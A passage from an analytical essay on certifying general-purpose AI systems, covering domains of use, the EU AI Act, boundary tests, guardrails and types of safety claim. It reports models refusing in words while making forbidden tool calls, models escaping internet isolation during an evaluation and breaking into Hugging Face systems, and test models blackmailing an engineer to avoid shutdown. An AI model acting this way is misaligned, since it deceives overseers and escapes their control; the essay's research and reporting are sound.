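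The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The error came mainly from a mismatch between the replay software and the real product. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. New kinds of user requests, which should be the main problem for a system without a fixed domain, caused comparatively little error.

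But these were chat conversations, and the team excluded business customers and conversations with attached files. The team warns that the results don't show what would happen after a sudden change in what a model can do. Going from a chatbot that recommends a television to one that can buy it is such a change. A replay of one million conversations will also probably miss a disastrous failure that occurs once in 10 million.

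The defender's second argument is that broad competence makes unfamiliar inputs less dangerous. A network trained only to find runways may mark the corners of a closed one with confidence, because its training data included no examples of the crosses painted on closed runways. A general-purpose model has probably been trained on text that explains what the crosses mean. In Ünal and colleagues' tests, the best vision-language models recognised most road conditions without training for the task, which a narrow detector could not have done.

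This seems right for honest mistakes. An unfamiliar request is probably less likely to confuse a dot than an unfamiliar object is to confuse a narrow perception model. However, the same breadth also lets a model recognise a test, and it widens the range of effects a mistake can have. Avoiding a collision is the right response to most strange objects on a road, but there is no equivalent rule for strange requests.

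So the differences in description and evidence look like differences of degree, and better records of use should narrow them. Test recognition is harder to dismiss, because collecting more evidence doesn't help if the evidence is unrepresentative.

The missing domain is also partly a commercial choice. OpenAI could sell an agent that only orders groceries from three shops, and somebody could write an ODD for it. Drive Pilot's weak sales suggest why a company might not want to sell such a limited product.

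### What the EU AI Act asks for instead

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, bases most of its safety requirements on how a system is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (the company that puts it on the market under its name) must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the act's requirements on risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight.

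The assessment rests on the system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. This purpose plays much the same role as an ODD, although the act prescribes no list of attributes. The definition covers sales material and promotional statements as well as the instructions, so a provider can't easily state a narrow use in the manual and advertise a wider one.

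Article 53 gives providers of general-purpose models separate duties that don't depend on a particular use. They must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The documentation must state the model's intended tasks, but no authority checks whether the model is safe at each one.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". Under the act, a model is presumed to be in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must test them, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties concern what a model might be able to do anywhere, so they are closer to a safety case based on capabilities than to one based on a domain.

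| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| The European Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models sold before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The last two dates are later than in the original act. The EU postponed them in 2026 through an amending law, the AI Omnibus.

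Article 25 connects the two sets of rules. A firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes the intended purpose of an existing system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and supply information, unless it has clearly ruled out such a change.

Suppose a shop owner in Lyon asks a dot to rank 80 job applications. Filtering applications is a high-risk use. If OpenAI did not intend dots for hiring, the shop owner may have changed the dot's intended purpose and, once the rules apply, may have to carry out a conformity assessment for a model that nobody in the shop can inspect. If "built to handle everything" already includes hiring, OpenAI may be the provider of a high-risk system and would have to assess a purpose with no limits. OpenAI could avoid this by excluding hiring in its terms.

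The EU AI Act works better for a company that builds a product around one use. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, gives the example of a software firm that connects a general-purpose model to a system for screening job applicants. The firm decides what the system is for, so it can describe the operating conditions and test the system under them. It still depends on the model's developer for information about training and known weaknesses, and Teichmann notes that this information is less useful when the developer's documentation is incomplete.

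## Can a general-purpose model be certified one application at a time?

An assessor of the applicant-screening tool in Teichmann's example could look for what might go wrong in screening and ignore everything else the underlying model can do. If authorities approved each such product separately, nobody would need to write an ODD for the model as a whole.

### Khlaaf's ODD for AI systems

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a paper from the security company Trail of Bits, proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model. Most assessments of AI systems examine general properties without considering where the system will be used. Khlaaf considers this intractable for general models because they have too many applications, each with its own risks. Aviation authorities avoid the problem by certifying a particular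 design against specific airworthiness requirements, and they have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. Even when a hazard recurs across uses, Khlaaf wants it assessed for each one, because the same error can have different consequences in a hospital than in a newsroom.

Aviation authorities certify engines separately from aircraft, and one engine design can power several kinds of aircraft. An engine does one job, and its maker can state limits for thrust and temperature. A general-purpose model is also a component, but nobody can list its limits in that way.

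Khlaaf's ODD has five categories. The last column of this table fills them in for a hypothetical app that prescribes acne creams. The hazard is that the app prescribes a pregnant patient a retinoid, a type of acne drug that doctors avoid in pregnancy.

| Category | What the assessor records | Acne app |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use, such as law, finance or human health | Human health |
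| Users and agents | The people involved, including those who supply data or supervise the system | The patient |
| Vector | The part of the system where the hazard arises | The interface, because its questionnaire omits pregnancy |
| Protected characteristics | Characteristics of people whom the harm may affect more than others | Pregnancy |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose, such as data, equipment or money | Money, if the patient sues |

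One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin-cancer classifier whose training images include too few people with darker skin, so it misses more of their cancers. To find such hazards, assessors work through the subcategories and consider how they interact. The baseline list has eight kinds of people, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset, which makes 1,064 combinations for a single application, not counting vectors.

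This is a thorough way to look for hazards, but it defines the domain only loosely. "Human health" includes both acne and heart surgery. Vectors and assets don't describe conditions of use, so an assessor couldn't use them to decide whether a request falls inside the domain. Khlaaf encourages organisations to add finer subcategories, and the acne app would need several, such as the patient's age and the severity of the acne. Without them, the categories work more like UL 4600's prompt elements than like ISO's attributes.

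The proposal also does not estimate the likelihood of harm. Khlaaf rates each hazard by severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and by frequency, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). A template in the paper rates the skin-cancer hazard 2B (critical and probable) but gives no data for the frequency rating. Khlaaf says that estimating likelihood is outside the paper's scope, and explains that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. An authority could therefore receive a complete assessment of the acne app and still not know whether its risk is at most r.

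### Do instructions keep a model within its application?

Approving a model for one application is of little use if it readily does other things. The simplest restriction is a system prompt, written instructions that the developer gives the model before any user's request. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well such instructions work by turning each model into 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each assistant's prompt listed its role, what it could and could not answer, and how to refuse.

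Each assistant received 50 questions within its scope and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects. The team also had a language model rewrite every exam question to look like a normal request to that assistant. For the medical scheduler, an arithmetic problem might become a question about spacing appointments. The table shows English-language results for six of the models.

| Model | In-scope requests accepted | Plain out-of-scope requests accepted | Disguised out-of-scope requests accepted |
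|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 1.6% | 36.7% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 0.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 0.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 30.3% | 95.8% |

Plain requests are a poor test of the boundary. Qwen-3 refused almost all of them but accepted most of the same questions when they were disguised. Answering one disguised request also made a model more likely to answer the next. As a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 normally refused 69% of disguised requests, but only 3% once it had answered one.

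Lei and colleagues tried two short additions to the user's message. The first was an instruction to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. With this instruction, Llama-3.3 accepted only 14.6% of disguised requests and still accepted 98% of legitimate ones. But the same instruction cut the acceptance of legitimate requests by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, from 97% to 57%. The second addition was an instruction to restate the request in its simplest form before responding. It reduced GPT-5's acceptance of disguised requests from 36.7% to 25.5%, while its acceptance of legitimate ones barely fell.

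These percentages don't measure harm. A bank's chatbot that answers a geography question harms nobody, and it might still refuse to reveal a customer's balance. Lei and colleagues treat such answers as a sign that the developer has lost control of the assistant, which is plausible, but their test doesn't establish it. The newest models they tested date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

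Even a low acceptance rate for out-of-domain requests can be too high when users try repeatedly. Unlike rain on a road, a person who wants free use of a bank's chatbot can deliberately look for gaps in its ODD by rewording a request. If each attempt has an independent 4.8% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.952²⁰, or about 63%. With a 0.8% chance per attempt, it is still about 15%.

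### Putting a mathematical limit on out-of-scope answers

A developer would prefer a limit that holds for every possible wording of a request, including those that no tester has tried. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, derive one by adding a second, much smaller model. They train this guide, G, only on text from the intended domain, and they never show it the user's request. The large model, L, writes the answers. For a medical chatbot, the system works as follows:

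1. L receives the request x and proposes an answer y, which is N tokens long. The system records L(y|x), the probability that L gave to exactly that answer.
2. The system calculates G(y), the probability that G would produce the same words without any request.
3. If L(y|x) is at most 2ᵏᴺ × G(y), the user receives the answer. The developer chooses k, and a lower k makes the check stricter.
4. Otherwise, the system discards the answer and L tries again. After T failed attempts, the system declines to answer.

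For every request x, the probability that the user receives the answer y is then at most

T × 2ᵏᴺ × G(y).

This is because an answer can pass step 3 only if L's probability of proposing it was at most 2ᵏᴺ × G(y), and T attempts can raise that probability by a factor of at most T. The limit doesn't depend on the request x, so rewording the request can't increase it.

Suppose a user has tricked L into writing a plan for tax fraud. The plan and an ordinary answer about asthma are each 20 tokens long, with k = 8 and T = 1.

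| | Asthma answer | Tax-fraud plan |
|---|---|---|
| L's probability for each token | 2⁻¹ | 2⁻¹ |
| G's probability for each token | 2⁻⁶ | 2⁻¹² |
| Ratio for each token (at most 2⁸ passes) | 2⁵, passes | 2¹¹, fails |
| Limit for the whole answer | 2¹⁶⁰ × 2⁻¹²⁰ = 2⁴⁰ | 2¹⁶⁰ × 2⁻²⁴⁰ = 2⁻⁸⁰ |

A probability can't exceed 1, so a limit of 2⁴⁰ leaves the asthma answer unrestricted. The limit for the tax-fraud plan is about 1 in 10²⁴, so the plan could pass the check only if L would almost never write it.

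Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model and a 184-million-parameter guide. They set k so that the check wrongly rejected 10% of genuine medical answers. At least 95% of the out-of-scope answers in their test set then had a limit below 1 in 10 billion.

A stricter limit makes the system less useful. Without the check, the large model scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a test of medical questions. With the check, the team counted a question as correct only if the check also accepted the answer. The score fell to 66.7% with a limit of 1 in 100,000 for every out-of-scope answer in the team's test set, and to 47.7%, a loss of about a third, with a limit of 1 in 10 billion. For a service with ten requests a second whose operator can tolerate one out-of-scope response a year, Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about 1 in a billion, which is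 closer to the stricter of these two settings.

The guarantee is also narrower than it sounds, because it limits the probability of one exact text, while someone who wants a tax-fraud plan will accept any wording. If each of the 20 tokens in the example had two acceptable options, there would be 2²⁰ versions of the plan, and their limits would add up to 2²⁰ × 2⁻⁸⁰ = 2⁻⁶⁰, which is still tiny. With 16 options per token, the sum would be 1, which would guarantee nothing. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list every forbidden text, so they certify the system against a finite sample. Short answers get weaker protection. With the same figures, the limit for a five-token answer is about 1 in a million.

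The guide never receives the request, so it can't assess whether an answer fits the question. For example, "once a year" is a sensible answer to how often a tax report is due but a bad answer to how often to shower. A small guide may also fail to distinguish two similar sentences with opposite meanings. The method can therefore keep a medical chatbot on medical subjects, but it provides no evidence that the medical advice is right. A certification claim would still need separate evidence about the risk inside D.

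### Rules that ordinary software can enforce

Many products built on language models also take actions, such as cancelling a booking, through tool calls, which are structured commands that the model sends to other software. A program can check a command before it runs. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls such checks symbolic guardrails. For example, an airline's assistant should cancel a ticket only for the passenger who owns it. Its developer can write that rule into the prompt and hope the model follows it, or have the booking software reject the command if the requester's name differs from the name on the ticket.

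Hong and colleagues examined the rules for three assistants, which handled airline bookings, car controls and medical records. They judged that software could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements (74%), and that all but five of the 93 needed only simple checks. They then ran GPT-5 with and without the checks.

| Assistant | Tasks that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | With checks | Tasks completed, without checks | With checks |
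|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 20% | 0% | 68% | 70% |
| Car controls | 21% | 0% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | 23% | 0% | 59% | 67% |

The zeros follow from the design, since the software blocks every command that breaks one of these rules. The completion rates are more surprising, because one might expect restrictions to make an assistant less useful. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked command returns an error message, which lets the model correct itself instead of finishing the task wrongly. The gain for airline bookings was too small to be statistically significant, but there was no sign that the checks made any assistant worse.

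Software can't check whether an assistant has invented a fact, used the right tone or correctly judged that a customer asked for compensation. It could enforce 17 of 18 requirements for the car but only 34 of 57 for medical records. Ten of those 34 also needed medical knowledge that the team didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug. The medical rules came from language models because the original test had none, so the exact share means little. Still, fixed rules may well cover less of medicine than of car controls such as fog lights.

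The same work supports Khlaaf's case for narrow assessments. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security tests for AI agents, and 85% stated no verifiable requirement. Many relied on the agent's common sense, and others required it to refuse anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Only five tests, all for agents with a fixed range of tasks, had verifiable rules for the agent's behaviour across all its tasks. None of the 55 tests for general-purpose agents did. A developer can list what an airline assistant must never do because it has only a few tools, but an agent with a web browser and a command line can do harm in far more ways.

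### Safe words and unsafe actions

An assessor who reads only a model's replies can miss what it does. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields and asked them for things they should refuse, such as patients' records. In some runs, a model refused in writing but had already made the forbidden tool call. Even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised, this happened in 219 runs, or about 5%. When the prompt instead encouraged GPT-5.2 to use its tools, 79% of its written refusals came with a forbidden call.

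Safety also varied by field. The table gives the share of runs without a forbidden call under a neutral prompt.

| Field | Average of six models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 56% | 98% | 48% |
| Legal | 54% | 94% | 44% |
| Pharmaceutical | 33% | 90% | 16% |
| Financial | 33% | 80% | 26% |
| Computer infrastructure | 21% | 49% | 38% |
| Education | 20% | 67% | 12% |

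An authority that approved Claude Sonnet 4.5 for human resources because of its 98% rate there would learn little about how the model handles passwords on a company's servers. A good rate in one field can also hide other problems. All six models did best in human resources and law, but legal requests accounted for almost half of the 219 cases in which a model refused in words and acted anyway.

Some of the differences between models reflect caution more than judgement. Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its neutral runs, so those runs could not include a forbidden call. Among runs where the models did use tools, 11% to 24% had no forbidden calls, depending on the model. All of the requests were attempts to obtain something forbidden, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

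The wording of the system prompt mattered as much as the field. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs with the cautious prompt and in 16% with the prompt that encouraged tool use. Software that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data from every model but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted those calls. An approval would therefore have to cover the whole product: the model, its prompt, its tools and the checks around them.

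Such an approval would also expire quickly. In Hong and colleagues' airline test, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced rule-breaking from 52% of tasks to 20%. An authority couldn't have known about this improvement without repeating the test. If 40 approved products use the same model and its developer replaces it three times a year, authorities face 120 reassessments a year. A company can avoid reassessment by keeping the old version, as EASA requires for aircraft, but it then forgoes the improvements.

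### An app that prescribes acne treatments

Utah's prescribing pilot shows how narrow an application can be. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year trial of an app that issues first prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the app serves adults in Utah, offers only treatments applied to the skin, and excludes severe acne. It uses photographs of the face and structured medical information to select from preapproved treatment plans, and can't compose its own prescriptions.

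Physicians review less as the trial proceeds.

| Stage | Patients | Physician's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the app has issued them |
| 3 | No number given | Reviews a sample each week |

The short list of treatments limits the harm the app can do when it fails to detect that a case is outside its domain. Suppose a patient has rosacea, a different skin condition that can look like acne, and the app doesn't detect the difference. The worst the app can do is prescribe an unsuitable acne treatment and delay the right one. In the earlier formula for total risk, the list reduces U, the risk while the system keeps operating after an undetected exit. A car's ODD can't set a comparable limit on the damage the car can do if it fails to detect fog.

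The stages provide only a little evidence about risk inside the domain. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the rate of such reactions. If none of 500 patients has one, the bound is 0.6%. A reaction that affects one patient in 2,000 would probably go unseen in both stages. Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At 96%, a reviewer would disagree with about 20 of 500 prescriptions, and in the second stage the patients would already have those prescriptions. A disagreement doesn't necessarily mean harm, since two dermatologists may well choose different creams for the same patient.

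Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objected to this kind of design in May, before the acne trial began. The consumer group warned that when physicians check only the first cases, human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The acne trial's weekly samples partly address this, although a sample can miss a rare error. Physicians in Utah had concerns as well. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter about an earlier pilot by the company Doctronic, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

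Utah doesn't present these agreements as certification. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. In material on another pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce states that such an agreement does not endorse or approve the technology. The state also can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the trial raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needs federal review. So the pilot covers one product for one purpose, as Khlaaf recommends, but no authority has certified that its risk is at most r.

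### One model under two sets of access rules

Anthropic drew a very different boundary in November 2026, when it released one underlying model under two names. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable is available to the general public with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

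In ISO's terms, the boundary of the Utah pilot's acne app is restrictive, because it excludes every task except one. Fable's boundary is permissive. Its safeguards restrict certain dangerous work in two fields, but a user can still ask for a contract, a diet plan or a program that runs a warehouse. Nobody has assessed each of those uses separately, and the boundary doesn't require it.

Mythos adds a limit on who may use the model, which corresponds to the users in Khlaaf's ODD. A limit on topics isn't enough, because a hospital's security team and a criminal may both ask how to exploit the same flaw in a program, and the request may not reveal which of them sent it. Checking the organisation beforehand provides information that the request lacks, but it doesn't restrict what an approved organisation does next. An employee could misuse the access or lose the password.

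The split also shows why sharing a model isn't enough to transfer an approval. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, but evidence that Fable refuses a dangerous request doesn't show whether Mythos would.

### Uses that nobody submits

One objection to approving applications one at a time is that it covers only those that somebody submits. Nolla Health submitted its acne app to the state, but a person who photographs a rash and asks a general chatbot which cream to buy submits nothing, and neither does the shop owner in Lyon who asks a dot to rank job applicants. There may be far more such uses than approved products. The people most likely to cause serious harm, such as someone who wants help with a cyberattack, also have a strong reason not to apply.

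Khlaaf replies that safety engineers have never evaluated a system for every conceivable task before assessing it for a particular one, and that it would be unproductive to assume they must. An approval for the acne app is useful to its patients even if nobody can evaluate the chatbot. Hong and colleagues make a similar case for businesses. They believe that agents with fixed tasks can be safe and useful in many settings where general-purpose agents remain too risky.

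This is a good reason to assess applications, but it only partly answers the objection. Type approval protects the public because a manufacturer may not sell an unapproved car. Approving AI applications would protect the public in the same way only if the law also prohibited unapproved ones, at least where mistakes are serious. The EU AI Act moves in that direction for high-risk uses such as hiring. A regulator can enforce such a rule against a company that sells a screening tool, because the company has a product, customers and something to lose. Enforcing it against millions of chatbot users is much harder, and the regulator would usually learn of a forbidden use only after something had gone wrong.

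For those uses, the only restrictions that always apply are the ones the developer builds into the model or the service around it, such as Fable's safeguards. A developer can test these without knowing each user's purpose, but the tests have to show what the model can't or won't do for anyone, which is a different claim from saying it is safe to use for acne.

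## Can a safety claim rest on something other than a domain of use?

A safety claim can rest on what a model can't do. If a model can't help anyone carry out a cyberattack, its developer doesn't need to know who is asking or why, so the claim covers every use without a list of conditions. Developers and regulators have also tried to base claims on how carefully a company works, on what a competent person would manage, and on the values that training gives a model.

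### Showing that a model can't do it

The capability claim is:

*The model can't cause this harm, whoever uses it and for whatever purpose.*

Researchers developed this argument in 2024, when they began adapting safety cases to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Clymer and colleagues published a framework for such arguments the same year. Feakins, Habli and Morgan report in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built on this framework with a template for arguing that a model can't carry out cyberattacks.

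The developer first describes how the harm would happen. For example, an attacker has to find a flaw in a program, write code that exploits it and get into a network unnoticed. The developer then tests the model on these steps, trying to bring out its full capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists this kind of testing as an element that developers' policies share. If the model fails at a step that every attack needs, the developer concludes that it can't carry out the attack.

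The evidence is therefore a series of failed attempts, which only weakly supports a claim that the model "can't" do something. Suppose testers give a model 300 attempts to write a working exploit, and all of them fail. By the rule of three, they can be about 95% confident that its success rate is at most 1% per attempt. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the model had a 74% chance of passing the test, yet an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

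The claim fails if a later user can get more out of the model than the testers did. This hardly matters for a weak model, which would fail even with much better tools. As models improve, the margin shrinks, and a better tool or more copies working together can be enough for them to succeed. OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on one mathematics problem, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Testing a single agent gives little evidence of what such a group could do.

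OpenAI has already had to give up the claim in cybersecurity. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg in December that OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a high risk. By September 2026, OpenAI had its first Critical model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

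Testing had also become dangerous by then. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Testing a claim of inability is therefore riskiest for a developer when the claim is least likely to be true.

OpenAI now bases its safety claims mainly on safeguards. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, meaning behaviour that follows the developer's intentions and accepts human oversight. A month later, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI wants this documentation to amount to a safety case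 but calls that an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, applies this approach to three stages: research, staff use and public release. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review assesses the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model, as 日本時事新聞 reports. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolating and monitoring the model. After release, it relies more on the model's behaviour, on software that blocks dangerous requests and on investigating misuse. A safety claim of this kind depends on particular safeguards working for particular users, and no longer on the model being harmless in anyone's hands.

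Feakins and colleagues, safety engineering researchers at the University of York, think the 2024 approach was flawed from the start. They object to treating a system as safe because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, with tests as one check among many. They also criticise the cyberattack template for supporting a claim of "no risk" directly with evidence, without an argument for why that evidence is enough.

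Their remedy is to gather evidence at every stage from design to retirement, and OpenAI's plans for training move in that direction. But this evidence would only partly support the inability claim, because nobody chooses a model's abilities one by one, the way an engineer chooses the thickness of a turbine blade. In *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases can still help demonstrate safety to decision-makers, and they list open questions about the method.

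### Certifying the developer

A process claim is about the company:

*The developer finds and handles serious risks competently throughout the model's life.*

An inspector can check a claim about how a developer manages risk without knowing what anyone will use the model for. The evidence is written procedures, risk assessments, incident reports and audits. The claim can also still hold when the model changes, which is useful when a developer releases a new one every few months.

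The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI takes this approach in part. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the code and a similar Californian law. The framework covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models used only inside the company, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework sets out risk tiers, monitoring and incident response, and that OpenAI reviews it at least once a year and must also update it after a material change in a model's capabilities.

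The code includes an assessment of each model, so it covers more than process. But the developer proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and no authority sets a value for r. The UN's vehicle rules, by contrast, require both a safety case for the automated driving system and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management.

An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows the difference between a claim about a process and a claim about a model. An agent in training got limited internet access through a misconfigured system and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the task after two and a half hours and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. An auditor could reasonably judge that most of the process worked, though OpenAI was slow to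 stop the task. But a claim that the model couldn't reach the internet would have been false.

The definition of risk also leaves out harm spread across many small incidents. Blockport reports that OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Suppose a chatbot holds a billion conversations a week and gives dangerously wrong medical advice in one of every 10 million. It would endanger 100 people a week, but in 100 separate incidents, none of which meets the definition.

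Who does the checking also matters. Inside OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest and publication.

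These assessors can probably learn much more than an outsider who reads a company's reports. But OpenAI selected them, and it has also published the areas it wants outside assessors to test and the principles it wants them to follow, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A car maker can't choose its approval authority's tests. OpenAI also supports Californian bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors.

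The claim is a poor guide to safety if a competent process can still produce a dangerous model. In older industries, accident records give some idea of which procedures work. Frontier developers have followed their current procedures for only a few months, so no comparable record exists for them. Feakins and colleagues argue that good organisation matters more as systems become more capable, because the systems are so hard to understand. That seems right, but it makes good organisation a condition for trusting the other evidence, which is still missing.

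### What would a competent person manage?

A standard based on human performance also seems to avoid the need for a domain:

*The system does each task at least as safely as a competent person would.*

A safety claim can rest on a comparison between the system and people doing the same task. SAE International uses a similar standard for Level 5, which requires the car to handle whatever a typically skilled driver can, and the UN rules refer to a competent driver. The method works for driving because drivers all do the same task and must pass a test, and because there are decades of crash statistics.

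A general-purpose model has no such obvious counterpart. Suppose people send it photographs of moles, and it misses 5% of skin cancers. Whether that supports a safety claim depends entirely on which alternative the model is compared with.

| Person | Cancers missed | Does the model meet the standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist | 3% | No |
| Family doctor | 10% | Yes |
| Patient deciding alone | 40% | Yes |

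The model should be compared with the patient's own judgement if the patient would otherwise have asked nobody, and with a dermatologist if the patient cancels an appointment because the model was reassuring. The model usually can't distinguish between these patients, so a regulator would have to choose a standard without knowing which kind of patient will be using it.

Each comparison also takes a lot of work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, measured how well AI agents could train a model out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. They asked 28 experienced researchers to develop methods for the same benchmarks, with up to eight hours each, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. This human baseline covers only up to eight hours' work on these benchmarks, and researchers with a month might do better.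 A claim about everything a dot can do would need a similar study for every kind of task, including many for which nobody has defined competence, such as rearranging volunteers' shifts.

Some tasks have no human baseline, because no person can do what 10,000 agents do together. Even where an error rate matches the human one, the harm may be distributed very differently. Suppose each of 1,000 pharmacists has a 1% chance of overlooking a particular dangerous combination of drugs. If their mistakes are independent, about ten will overlook it. If all 1,000 instead rely on one model that has a 1% chance of the same gap, the average is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none will miss the combination and a 1% chance that they all will.

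The human baseline fails when nobody can identify the right person to compare against, or when matching that person's average doesn't limit the damage. It also needs something like a domain, because nobody can compare results until "the same task" is defined.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's call for limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities. At each threshold, developers would show that their safeguards are adequate. Human ability is a ceiling here on what a model can do without further evidence, whereas for a driver it is a minimum level of skill. The proposal doesn't specify the thresholds.

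### Training values that hold in new situations

A disposition claim is about what a model would choose to do:

*The model won't knowingly cause serious harm, even in situations that nobody has tested.*

Such a claim, if true, would cover uses that nobody submits for approval, and it would still hold when the model is capable of the harm. The evidence for it comes from training a model in one kind of situation and testing it in another.

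*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's most detailed experiments of this kind. They began with a test that places a model in a fictional dilemma. In one scenario, the model has access to a company's email, which shows that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed the engineer. Other scenarios tempted a model to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

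The team trained Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on different sets of examples and measured how often it took the tempting action across the three kinds of scenario. The amounts are in tokens.

| Additional training | Amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million | About 3% |
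| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The last row matters most for a safety claim. Its examples differ a lot from the test, because a person has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Yet they worked as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas like those in the test. The model trained on advice also showed the least misaligned behaviour in a separate, broader set of automated audits, where training on near-copies of the test had not reduced misbehaviour.

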